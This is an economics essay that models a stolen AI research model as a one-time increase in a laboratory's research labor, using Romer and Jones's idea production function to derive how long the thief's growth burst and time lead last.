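# A Stolen Research-Automating AI Model as a One-Time Increase in Research Labor

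## How economists model the production of ideas

Economists who study long-run growth treat technical progress as something that researchers produce. Their equation for this, the idea production function, gives the rate of new ideas from the amount of research labor and the stock of existing ideas. The same equation can be applied to a stolen AI model. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers steals a copy of another company's model, and running it adds as much AI research labor as 200 more researchers would. The laboratory's software will now improve faster than before. The faster pace might be permanent, or it might last for some years and then return to the old pace, leaving the laboratory with better software than it would otherwise have had. The outcome depends mostly on one exponent in the equation, whose value growth economists debated for part of the 1990s.

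### The equation, one symbol at a time

Economic models of idea production start from the fact that ideas, such as a product design, are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes them from rival goods, such as an engineer's working day, which one person's use denies to everyone else. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To make 200,000 a year, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage. Doubling every input, including design work, therefore more than doubles output.

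Computer code is also nonrival, and Romer used it to show that a nonrival good can still be excludable, because the owner can keep others from using it by law or by encryption. If that protection fails, the code works just as well for whoever obtains it. An AI model is a file of this kind, so a thief can take a copy while the owner keeps the original.

The idea production function is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

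A is the idea stock, the accumulated level of technology. For a whole economy that means productivity; for an AI laboratory it means the efficiency of its software. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the amount added to the stock per year. L is effective research labor, with human and AI researchers counted together in units of one human researcher, so that the laboratory above goes from 100 to 300. The constant δ only sets the units. Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for percentage growth, which is easier to think about:

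growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

Take the laboratory before the theft, set A at 1, and choose δ so that A is growing at 20 percent a year. (These are made-up figures, to show the working.)

The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the staff to 200 doubles growth to 40 percent, but if λ is 0.5, growth rises only by a factor of the square root of two, to about 28 percent. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) gives the usual reason for expecting λ to be below 1: people searching at the same time duplicate one another's work, so twice as many people may make less than twice as many new discoveries.

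The exponent β, the fishing-out parameter, governs how fast ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Jones compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. But old discoveries also make today's researchers more productive, an effect Jones calls standing on shoulders. β captures the net effect of the two. Suppose A doubles while the staff stays at 100.

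| β | Growth of A after A has doubled | Researchers needed to restore 20 percent growth (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 17.4% | 115 |
| 1 | 10% | 200 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 800 |

When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to the stock of ideas as it grows, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. Each researcher's absolute additions shrink if β is above 1. Many papers write φ for 1−β, so a β of 3 is a φ of −2. The table's middle range is plausible, since *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) puts β at about 0.2 for the density of computer chips and about 3 for the US economy.

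### Romer's case and Jones's correction

Romer's own equation sets β at 0 and λ at 1. (Romer measured research labor by human capital, not headcount, but the form is the same.) With these values, A drops out of the growth rate, which becomes δ · L, so tripling the number of researchers permanently triples the growth rate. Growth in the example laboratory's software would rise from 20 percent a year to 60 percent, and the gap between that software and what the laboratory would have had without the theft would widen without limit.

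Romer acknowledged how much depended on that exponent, and wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If research productivity failed to keep pace with A, growth would slow. Romer kept the simple form partly because it made the algebra tractable, and partly because recent history gave no evidence that research opportunities were running out. Romer added that whether they were running out was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve.

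Five years later, in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) tested whether growth is proportional to research labor. If it is, doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million about four decades later. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Yet productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it gradually declined in Japan and France.

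Jones also showed how little US growth had changed. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 overestimates income per person in that year by only about 5 percent.

Jones's estimate of the change in growth is imprecise. His 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so growth could have doubled. But under Romer's equation, a fivefold rise in researchers should raise growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. A more serious objection is that ideas cross borders, so a country's growth need not follow its own research. Jones replied that pooling France, Germany, Japan and the United States does not change the result, because research labor rose steeply in all four.

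In a companion paper of the same year, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones proposed a version of Romer's model that fits this record. Inventors still do research for profit, but β is now above 0, so each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. Some later economists tried to keep β at 0 within each product line while letting the number of lines grow, but the case against a β of 0 in the aggregate equation looks strong.

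### The balanced growth rate

Economists call a model with β above 0 a semi-endogenous growth model. Growth still comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows, and the model takes that as given. Let research labor grow at a steady rate n, the research growth rate. The long-run growth of ideas then follows in three lines:

1. At any moment A grows at the rate g = δ · L^λ / A^β.
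2. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow at the same rate, so λ · n = β · g.
3. Hence g = (λ/β) · n, or r · n.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, and the path on which A grows at the constant rate r · n is the balanced growth path. With λ at 1 and β at 3, r is one third, so research labor growing at 3 percent a year sustains idea growth of 1 percent. The path is stable because if A grows faster than r · n, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator and idea growth slows. If A grows more slowly, idea growth speeds up.

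The long-run growth rate, r · n, does not depend on the level of L or on δ. A laboratory with 300 researchers and one with 100 have the same long-run growth rate if their research labor grows equally fast. If research labor stops growing, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

### Level effects and growth effects

A change has a growth effect if it raises the long-run growth rate. It has a level effect if it leaves the idea stock higher than it would have been but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Tripling research labor has a growth effect in Romer's equation and a level effect in Jones's.

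In this model, the theft speeds the laboratory up only temporarily, and the size of the level effect depends on r. The idea stock is proportional to L^r along a balanced growth path. If a laboratory triples its research labor and keeps it at three times what it would otherwise have been, its idea stock eventually becomes 3^r times as large as it would have been, which is three times if r is 1 and about 1.44 times if r is one third.

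US economic history suggests that a level effect can be large. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, asked why growth looked as steady as it would on a balanced growth path even though Americans were getting far more schooling and a growing share of workers were doing research. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of researchers in five rich countries (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom) grew by 4.8 percent a year, while total employment there grew by 1.2 percent. Average schooling among American adults rose from about 8.5 years to 12.5.

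In Jones's explanation, each of these increases had a level effect, with growth speeding up only temporarily as the economy moved to the new level. Because the increases kept coming, growth held steady at a rate well above what the economy could sustain. In one version of the accounting, rising research intensity (the share of workers who do research) contributed 49 percent of the growth in US output per hour, more schooling 32 percent, and the growing workforce 16 percent. Only the workforce contribution can continue forever, since the share of people in research and the share of life spent in school both have upper limits.

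These shares are imprecise because they depend on r, which Jones had to infer. Plausible values of r ran from 0.05 to about one third, and across that range the lasting component supplied between 3 and 20 percent of growth. The main finding, that most growth came from temporary forces, therefore holds across the range. It also holds if the count of researchers is far off. If research intensity had really grown half as fast as measured, the temporary forces would still explain 75 percent of growth.

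Jones (2021), the working-paper version of *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a similar result. It divides US growth of about 2 percentage points a year since the 1950s into 0.7 points from rising research intensity, 0.5 from education, 0.3 from population growth, 0.3 from better allocation of workers and capital, and 0.2 from more people in work. This is a back-of-the-envelope exercise, as Jones says, because the data provide only one number, the contribution of ideas, from which to estimate both r and the growth of research intensity. Jones therefore assumed that r was one third.

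Level effects can therefore sustain growth for decades, but in the United States they did so through a long series of increases. A single theft provides one increase, and the laboratory gets no more unless it steals again or finds more research labor some other way.

### From the economy to AI software

Economists have recently applied the equation, previously used for national economies, to AI laboratories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from Jones's 1995 model and defines A as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method produces an equally capable model with half the computation, A has doubled. One measure of A uses the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That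 amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means A grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

The model is a natural fit for algorithms because they are nonrival, laboratories employ people to improve them, and A has a unit that an outsider can at least try to measure. The simple version has no term for the computing power that researchers use for experiments, though Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of it as a possible bottleneck.

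They also point to a difference that matters more for stolen models. In Jones's economy the researchers are people, and their number does not depend on A. When AI does the research, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. If this loop is strong enough to outweigh fishing out, the growth rate of A can rise as A rises, without any growth in human labor or computing power. By their rough calculation, the loop is not yet that strong. Each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary score of what models can do, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. The figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though it has been climbing.

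A thief who runs the stolen model without improving it stays outside that loop, so the thief's research labor increases once and Jones's equation applies unchanged. But if the thief uses the resulting discoveries to build better AI researchers, L grows with A, and the theft is no longer a one-time increase in research labor.

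## What the thief gains and how to count it

A theft from an AI company adds to the thief's research labor only if the thief takes something that can do research. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. If the model can do research, copying its weights raises L. Stealing trade secrets about how to build models instead raises A, because they make the thief's software more efficient. A company can also make a partial copy of somebody else's model by training its own on that model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. None of these methods provides chips, so the thief still has to find computers to run or train models.

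### Labor theft and idea theft

Copying a weight file leaves the thief's A unchanged, because A is training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give a model's capability a separate symbol, C. Right after the theft, the thief can run a more capable model than it had before but cannot train one any more efficiently.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, makes a similar distinction between stealing a model's weights and stealing an algorithmic insight, its term for a technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems. A weight file gives a thief a working capability at once, with no further research. An algorithmic insight gives the thief a better way to build models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from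 human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they went on to train.

Insights are also harder to guard. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across laptops, documents, chat logs and the memories of its staff. A weight file is too big to leak through a window or a bugged meeting room, while a few lines of code or a remark at a party may be enough to reveal an insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing insights. The experts they consulted thought that methods aimed at people, such as bribery or drawing an employee into conversation, were highly feasible even for weak attackers. As the main defense, they propose dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it.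 At the strictest of their five security levels, researchers work only at approved sites, face travel restrictions and may live on site.

Idea theft is therefore probably the more common kind, but its effect on the thief's progress is less lasting.

### Why a one-time gain in ideas fades

Suppose that the example laboratory, growing at 20 percent a year, steals secrets that double A overnight, and that β is 1. Growth drops at once to 10 percent, as in the previous section's table, because the same 100 people now face harder ideas. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by β · A^(β−1) shows what happens next:

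d(A^β)/dt = β · δ · L^λ

There is no A on the right-hand side. The yearly addition to A^β depends only on research labor, so the laboratory adds the same amount with the stolen secrets as it would have added without them. The theft opens a gap in A^β on the first day, and that gap never grows or shrinks. Since A^β itself keeps rising, the gap becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total. If the theft multiplies the idea stock by k, from A₀ to k · A₀, then at any later time

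(A with theft / A without theft)^β = 1 + (k^β − 1) · (A₀ / A without theft)^β

The last term shrinks toward zero as the no-theft stock grows, and the ratio of the two stocks falls toward 1. The table below shows this for a doubling of A, assuming the laboratory hires fast enough that it would have kept growing at 20 percent a year without the theft.

| β | Lead after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
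|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 times | 2.00 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.2 | 1.78 times | 1.61 times | 1.38 times |
| 1 | 1.37 times | 1.14 times | 1.02 times |
| 3 | 1.10 times | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |

Without new hiring, the lead fades more slowly. With β at 1 and a constant staff of 100, after five years the laboratory's software is still 1.5 times as good as it would otherwise have been, and after ten years it is 1.33 times as good. Measured in time, the laboratory stays five years ahead of where it would have been. But the software's growth rate keeps falling, so five years of progress amount to a smaller and smaller percentage improvement.

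Stealing labor has the opposite effect. The thief has no lead in A on the first day, but the lead grows for as long as the thief keeps the extra researchers, approaching 3^r in the example where research labor triples.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues value stolen ideas more highly. They expect the advantage from a good idea to compound from one model generation to the next, which is partly why they rate some insights above any single model. The equation does not support compounding. Even with Romer's β of 0, a twofold lead stays twofold, and the studies of software and AI algorithms that Cunningham and colleagues cite put β above 0. A stolen technique can improve every later model, but the thief would have found many of the same techniques in time, or others as good, and each one it would have found anyway reduces the lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this when they discuss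 an insight's shelf life, which may be weeks or years. However, because A is a single number, the equation cannot represent a secret that the thief would never have discovered alone.

### Thefts that change both terms

Stealing a model's weights can bring the thief some ideas as well as labor, because the file gives away part of the model's design. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that it reveals the architecture (how the model's layers fit together) and little else about how the developer built it. In an online forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant notes that the file at least lists the model's arrays of numbers with their sizes, and often their names. A thief could probably find some missing details by trying the standard options. Another participant guesses that getting an unfamiliar model to run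 could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties it contains, but adds that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal some of the code too. Stolen code would also give the thief ideas.

A stolen model may also contain its owner's research. Banerjee argues that if a company trains a model on its internal documents, a thief could get trade secrets from the stolen copy by asking for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar leak inside companies, where a coding assistant that was trained on restricted code, or that can search it, can reveal it to employees who are not authorized to see it. Only training puts the code into the weights, so a thief who copies a model that searches a company database does not get the database.

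A thief with the weights can also distill from the stolen model as much as it likes, because the owner cannot cut off its access. This may make the thief's next model cheaper to train. Some secrets also raise L directly. For example, a better method for running models lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of automated researchers as proportional to this kind of efficiency.

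All these cases can go into the equation as two simultaneous changes, a step increase in L and a jump in A. The effect of the jump fades, while the increase in L lasts as long as the thief keeps the model running, so in the long run a mixed theft looks like a theft of labor alone. Leaving out the jump in A causes the largest errors in the early years, especially if the thief also took the code.

### Cases on the public record

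Most of the public evidence concerns distillation. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot AI, for example, trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The companies used resellers to get around regional restrictions and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection.

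Microsoft's security researchers had noticed this practice as early as 2024, when people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek took large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the law and policy forum Just Security.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and report that it shortens their development times and cuts their training costs. The company gets a more capable model sooner, and if that model can do research, L in the equation rises. But the company still has to pay for the training itself, and it gets only the abilities that its questions bring out. The agencies' list includes software engineering, mathematics and reasoning, which an AI researcher would need.

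According to the advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own software development. This looks more like borrowed labor. Such access adds to L without any copying and runs on the owner's chips, but it ends when the owner closes the account.

There are also criminal cases over stolen ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a Chinese national accused of uploading proprietary technical information from the large American technology firm where they had worked and leaving to start a company. But as of December 2026, there seems to be no reliable public report that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading company's most capable model. Such a theft could have gone unnoticed, or the victim could have kept quiet about it, but for now the labor theft modeled here is hypothetical.

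### Counting the added researchers

The size of a labor theft depends on two numbers. Let S be the researcher-equivalents that the theft adds, and let H be the thief's effective research labor just before it. The step multiple m is research labor just after the theft divided by research labor just before it:

m = (H + S) / H = 1 + S/H

For the example laboratory, S is 200 and H is 100, so m is 3. S depends on the thief's chips and H on the thief's staff, so m differs widely between thieves. Banerjee imagines a model that speeds up its owner's research fivefold and supposes that a thief who ran it would get the same gain, but that would be a coincidence.

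S is much harder to estimate than the number of people on a payroll. Chan and colleagues offer a method in two steps. First they estimate how many tokens a company's chips can generate in a day, which for OpenAI is about 10^13. Then they estimate how many tokens make up one day of a researcher's work. For this they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 5 · 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing gives

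10^13 / (5 · 10^5) = 2 · 10^7

or 20 million researcher-equivalents. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

Now suppose a thief has 1 percent of that computing power and uses all of it to run the stolen model. The thief can generate 10^11 tokens a day, and every figure falls by a factor of 100.

| | Tokens a day | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
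| OpenAI | 10^13 | 2 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| Thief with 1 percent | 10^11 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Its users' message counts suggested about 20 trillion, which agrees fairly well with the first estimate.

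The conversion into workers is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in a working day, and at that rate OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for what would take a person eight hours, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Comparing the chips' total computation with that of human brains, as some earlier work did, would give only about 100,000 workers, far below even the low estimate of Chan and colleagues.

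With 1 percent of 480,000 chips, the thief would have about 4,800. It may get fewer tokens from them than OpenAI would. Epoch AI assumed that companies use between 5 and 30 percent of their chips' theoretical capacity when running models, and a thief without the owner's software for running the model could end up near the bottom of that range. But the thief has no customers to serve, whereas OpenAI would have to turn away all of its customers to reach the full 20 million.

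The biggest assumption in Chan and colleagues' count of workers is that AI reaches the level of an expert researcher and costs no more to run than today's models. On their figures, the 200 extra researchers in the example laboratory would need only 10^8 tokens a day, or about five chips. If five chips could already do the work of 200 experts, AI research would look very different today.

OpenAI's own records suggest a more modest gain. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time for one AI agent. If each agent-workday were worth a day of human work, m would be 4.1. But agent-workdays measure running time, not research done. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful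 tasks of four to eight hours, and OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

### Adjusting for quality

Cunningham and colleagues propose a formula that takes quality into account. They write the effective number of AI researchers as

N = K · C^γ

K is the computing power used to run the model. For a single model, doubling the chips doubles both the number of copies and N. C is the model's capability, and γ determines how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. C is set equal to e^ECI, where ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and γ is estimated at about 0.15 to 0.3 on that scale. Each extra point on the index then raises N by 16 to 35 percent, and ten extra points multiply it by 4.5 to 20.

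The formula can correct an existing headcount but cannot produce one. For example, if the stolen model falls ten points short of the expert level that Chan and colleagues assume, the thief gains between 10,000 and 45,000 researcher-equivalents instead of 200,000.

This correction is rough. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the range for γ comes from dividing the results of two older studies that used different tasks and generations of models. The formula also implies that enough copies can make up for any lack of ability. Chan and colleagues doubt this, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If they are right, a stolen model well below expert level adds less than the formula suggests, and one well above it adds more. Even expert-level copies may add less than their number suggests if they duplicate one another's work.

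The quality adjustment also matters for S when the thief already runs its own AI researchers. The theft brings no chips, so the stolen model has to run on chips that were running something else. S is then only the difference between what those chips contribute with the stolen model and what they contributed before, and the old AI researchers count in H.

Suppose a thief has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to get 200,000 researcher-equivalents from the stolen model. If the chips previously did no research, m is 201. If they were running the thief's own model, which scores ten points lower on the index, that model already supplied between 10,000 and 45,000 researcher-equivalents, and m is between 4 and 18.

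## The burst of faster progress after the theft

The idea production function can be solved exactly when a thief's research labor suddenly rises by a factor of m, so m, n, λ and β are enough to calculate how the burst unfolds over time.

The solution assumes that the thief starts on its balanced growth path, that its research labor rises from L₀ to m · L₀ on the day of the theft, and that this labor then grows at the same rate n as before. The last assumption is generous to the thief, because it holds only if the thief adds chips for the stolen model as fast as it expands the rest of its research. If the stolen labor stays fixed instead, the multiple shrinks as the thief's own labor grows.

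### A running total of research

The equation that explained why a lead in stolen ideas fades also gives the solution here. If x stands for A^β, that equation is

dx/dt = β · δ · L^λ

This makes x a running total of all the research the thief has done, with λ allowing for duplication.

1. After the theft, L = m · L₀ · e^(nt), where t is the number of years since the theft. The yearly addition to x is therefore β · δ · L₀^λ · m^λ · e^(λnt).
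2. On the balanced growth path, A was growing at (λ/β) · n just before the theft. That rate also equals δ · L₀^λ / x₀, where x₀ is the running total at the time. Hence β · δ · L₀^λ = λ · n · x₀.
3. Adding up from the day of the theft to year t gives x = x₀ · [1 + m^λ · (e^(λnt) − 1)].
4. Without the theft, m would be 1 and the total would be x₀ · e^(λnt). Dividing one by the other gives 1 + (m^λ − 1) · (1 − e^(−λnt)).

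Raising this to the power 1/β turns x back into A:

A with theft / A without theft = [1 + (m^λ − 1) · (1 − e^(−λnt))]^(1/β)

The term 1 − e^(−λnt) is the share of the no-theft running total that dates from after the theft. The theft multiplies that later research by m^λ and does not change the earlier research. Over time, the earlier research becomes a negligible part of the total, so the ratio of the total with the theft to the total without it approaches m^λ. The corresponding ratio of idea stocks approaches m^(λ/β), or m^r, which agrees with the rule that the idea stock is proportional to L^r on a balanced growth path.

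*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) uses the same solution to study what happens to living standards when the population, and with it the supply of researchers, shrinks at a constant rate. Jones's formula becomes the one above when the rate of decline is replaced with a rate of growth and initial growth is set to m^λ · r · n. When research labor shrinks, the running total approaches a ceiling and the idea stock stops rising. A thief whose research labor was shrinking would still gain from stolen labor, but by less than m^r, because the research it did before the theft never becomes negligible. With Jones's illustrative values of 1 percent annual growth, a 1 percent annual decline in research labor, β of 3 and λ of 1, a tenfold increase in research labor would raise the final idea stock by a factor of 1.98, compared with 2.15 for a thief whose research labor was growing.

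### What happens to growth

The growth rate of A is δ · L^λ / A^β. The theft multiplies the top of this fraction by m^λ for good. The bottom starts at its no-theft value and climbs until it, too, is m^λ times as large. The growth rate, as a multiple of the old one, is therefore

m^λ / [m^λ − (m^λ − 1) · e^(−λnt)]

The growth multiple equals m^λ on the first day and 1 in the long run. In between, the growth multiple times the β power of the idea-stock multiple always equals m^λ, so the growth multiple must fall as the thief's software gets further ahead.

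In the laboratory that goes from 100 researchers to 300, software growth jumps from 20 percent a year to 60 percent if λ and β are both 1 and hiring would have sustained the 20 percent rate without the theft. Growth falls to 26 percent after five years and 22 percent after ten. By then the software is 2.7 times as good as it would have been without the theft, and the ratio is approaching three.

Stealing secrets that doubled A would have given this laboratory a bigger lead at first. After two years, either theft would leave the software 1.67 times as good as it would have been with no theft, and from then on stealing the model would give the bigger lead.

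### The lead in years

A multiple of the idea stock is hard to picture, and it depends on how one chooses to measure software. The time lead avoids that problem. If the thief has in year t the idea stock that it would otherwise have reached in year t + T, its time lead is T. Since the no-theft running total grows at the steady rate λ · n, the lead is

T = ln[1 + (m^λ − 1) · (1 − e^(−λnt))] / (λ · n)

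and in the long run it approaches ln(m)/n. This is the time the thief's own research labor would have needed to grow by the factor m. For the laboratory it is ln(3)/0.2, or about 5.5 years.

The long-run lead is ln(m)/n years, whatever the values of β and λ. Higher returns to research effort increase the thief's gain in ideas from the stolen labor, which is m^r, but they also increase the growth rate of ideas without the theft, which is r · n a year. The lead is the time the thief would have needed to make the same gain without the theft, or ln(m^r) divided by r · n, so r cancels. The same result follows from balanced growth, where each level of research labor has a corresponding idea stock. The theft gives the thief the research labor it would otherwise have had ln(m)/n years later, and eventually the idea stock it would have had then too.

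Given λ and n, the thief's lead does not depend on β at any date. λ does affect how soon the lead builds up. If researchers rarely duplicate one another's work, the stolen labor adds more to the running total in the early years, and the thief reaches its full lead sooner.

The time gained from a stolen model depends most on n, the growth rate of the actor's research labor. Tripling research labor moves an actor ahead by 37 years if its labor grows at 3 percent a year, but by only one year if its labor already triples every year. A fast-growing laboratory gains less time because it would soon have had the extra labor anyway.

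The length of the burst depends on how fast the thief was growing before the theft. A real laboratory may well be off its balanced growth path, for instance because it has just hired many researchers. If it was growing faster than r · n, its past research is small relative to what it now does each year, so the new research outweighs the old sooner and the burst ends sooner. The long-run multiple and lead stay the same.

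### A tenfold theft, year by year

AI companies grow much faster than national economies, so a more suitable example has research labor tripling every year, which makes n equal to ln 3, or about 1.1. If λ and β are both 0.5, then r is 1, and without the theft the idea stock also triples every year. That is somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold yearly gain in training efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for 2019 to 2026. The theft multiplies research labor by ten.

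| Years after the theft | Growth, as a multiple of the old rate | Idea stock, as a multiple of the no-theft level | Time lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 10.0 | 2.1 |

The one-year row shows how the formula works. By then, 42 percent of the no-theft running total would date from after the theft. The theft multiplies that part by the square root of ten, or 3.16, so the whole total is 1 + (2.16 × 0.42) = 1.91 times as large. Since 1/β is 2, the formula squares this ratio, which gives 3.7. Growth is 3.16 / 1.91 = 1.65 times the old rate.

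In that first year the thief's idea stock grows elevenfold instead of threefold. The stock would have grown 32-fold if growth had stayed at its initial pace all year, so the slowdown greatly reduces the thief's progress within months.

After three years, the thief's software is 7.5 times as good as it would have been without the theft, and the thief has almost nine tenths of the lead it will ever get. Growth is by then only 15 percent above the old rate, so an outsider who tracked the thief's rate of improvement might wrongly conclude that the theft no longer mattered.

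That lead is also smaller than the idea-stock column might suggest. For an actor that improves threefold every year, a tenfold better idea stock amounts to about two years and one month of its own progress.

### Why bigger thefts fade sooner

Excess growth is the amount by which growth exceeds the old rate. To find when it has halved, set the growth multiple minus 1 equal to half of m^λ − 1 and solve for t. The answer is

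ln(1 + m^(−λ)) / (λ · n)

which gets smaller as m gets larger. Under the same assumptions as in the tenfold example, thefts of different sizes compare as follows.

| m | Growth multiple at once | Excess growth halves after | Growth multiple after 1 year | After 3 years | Long-run lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.97 years | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.50 years | 1.65 | 1.15 | 2.1 years |
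| 100 | 10.00 | 0.17 years | 2.08 | 1.21 | 4.2 years |

A hundredfold increase in research labor makes the thief progress ten times as fast as before, but half of the extra speed is gone in about nine weeks. The speedup fades quickly because a larger research force adds more to the running total of research each week, and so takes less time to outweigh the earlier research.

A larger theft leaves the thief growing faster than a smaller one would at every later date, but the advantage becomes slight. However large the theft, growth after t years cannot exceed 1 / (1 − e^(−λnt)) times the old rate, which in this example is 2.37 times after one year and 1.24 times after three. Someone trying to judge the size of a theft from the thief's growth would therefore have to look early. By the third year, growth is 1.15 times the old rate after a tenfold theft and 1.21 times after a hundredfold theft,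 a difference that ordinary variation in research progress could easily hide.

The first halving is the quickest. When m is 10, it takes half a year, the second takes 0.71 years, and the time for later halvings approaches ln(2)/(λ · n), or 1.26 years. The burst therefore has a sharp peak and a longer tail, so a single half-life understates how long it lasts.

### A thief whose research base is not growing

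A thief that can neither hire nor buy more chips has an n of 0. It has no balanced growth path with lasting growth, so the formulas above do not apply directly, but the running total still works. Let g₀ be the growth rate of A just before the theft. Research labor is constant at m · L₀ afterwards, so the thief adds the same amount to the total every year, and

A = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · m^λ · t)^(1/β)

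The multiple m^λ and the time t appear only as a product, so the thief goes through the same sequence of improvements as it would have without the theft, but m^λ times as fast. Its time lead is (m^λ − 1) · t, which grows for as long as the thief keeps the extra labor. This fits the earlier result, because ln(m)/n has no upper limit as n approaches 0.

Suppose the laboratory's research labor would have stayed at 100 without the theft and stays at 300 with it. With λ and β at 1 and growth of 20 percent just before the theft, its software would have doubled after five years and tripled after ten. With the stolen labor, the software is four times as good after five years and seven times as good after ten. This puts the laboratory ten years ahead of its path without the theft after five years, and twenty years ahead after ten. But growth on that path keeps slowing, so each additional year of lead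 represents a smaller percentage improvement. The ratio of the idea stock with the theft to the stock without it approaches 3, which is m^r as before. The growth rates also converge. After ten years the laboratory grows at 8.6 percent with the theft, against 6.7 percent without it.

Growth of this kind keeps slowing but never stops. In *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2006) used Jones's model with a constant population to argue that growth theory pays too much attention to exponential growth and needs a broader concept of regular growth. In the laboratory's case, the software improves by the same absolute amount each year.

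Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the same equation to AI and notes that A cannot grow even exponentially if L is constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a fixed population of automated researchers. It compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more researchers. Ord writes this as L = C · A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. When L depends on A in this way, the running total is no longer a simple sum, and the formulas above no longer apply.

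### Transitions in the economics literature

Economists have studied similar transitions in richer models, which also include physical capital and often let people and companies decide how much research to do. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the thief's situation because it holds the share of labor in research fixed. As in the simple equation, a higher share has only a level effect. The paper also proves that the economy returns to its balanced growth path from any positive starting point, as long as existing knowledge does not on balance hold back new discoveries and the returns to accumulating capital and knowledge diminish strongly enough. Earlier proofs mostly covered economies that start close to the path, but a tenfold jump in research labor leaves the thief far from its new path.

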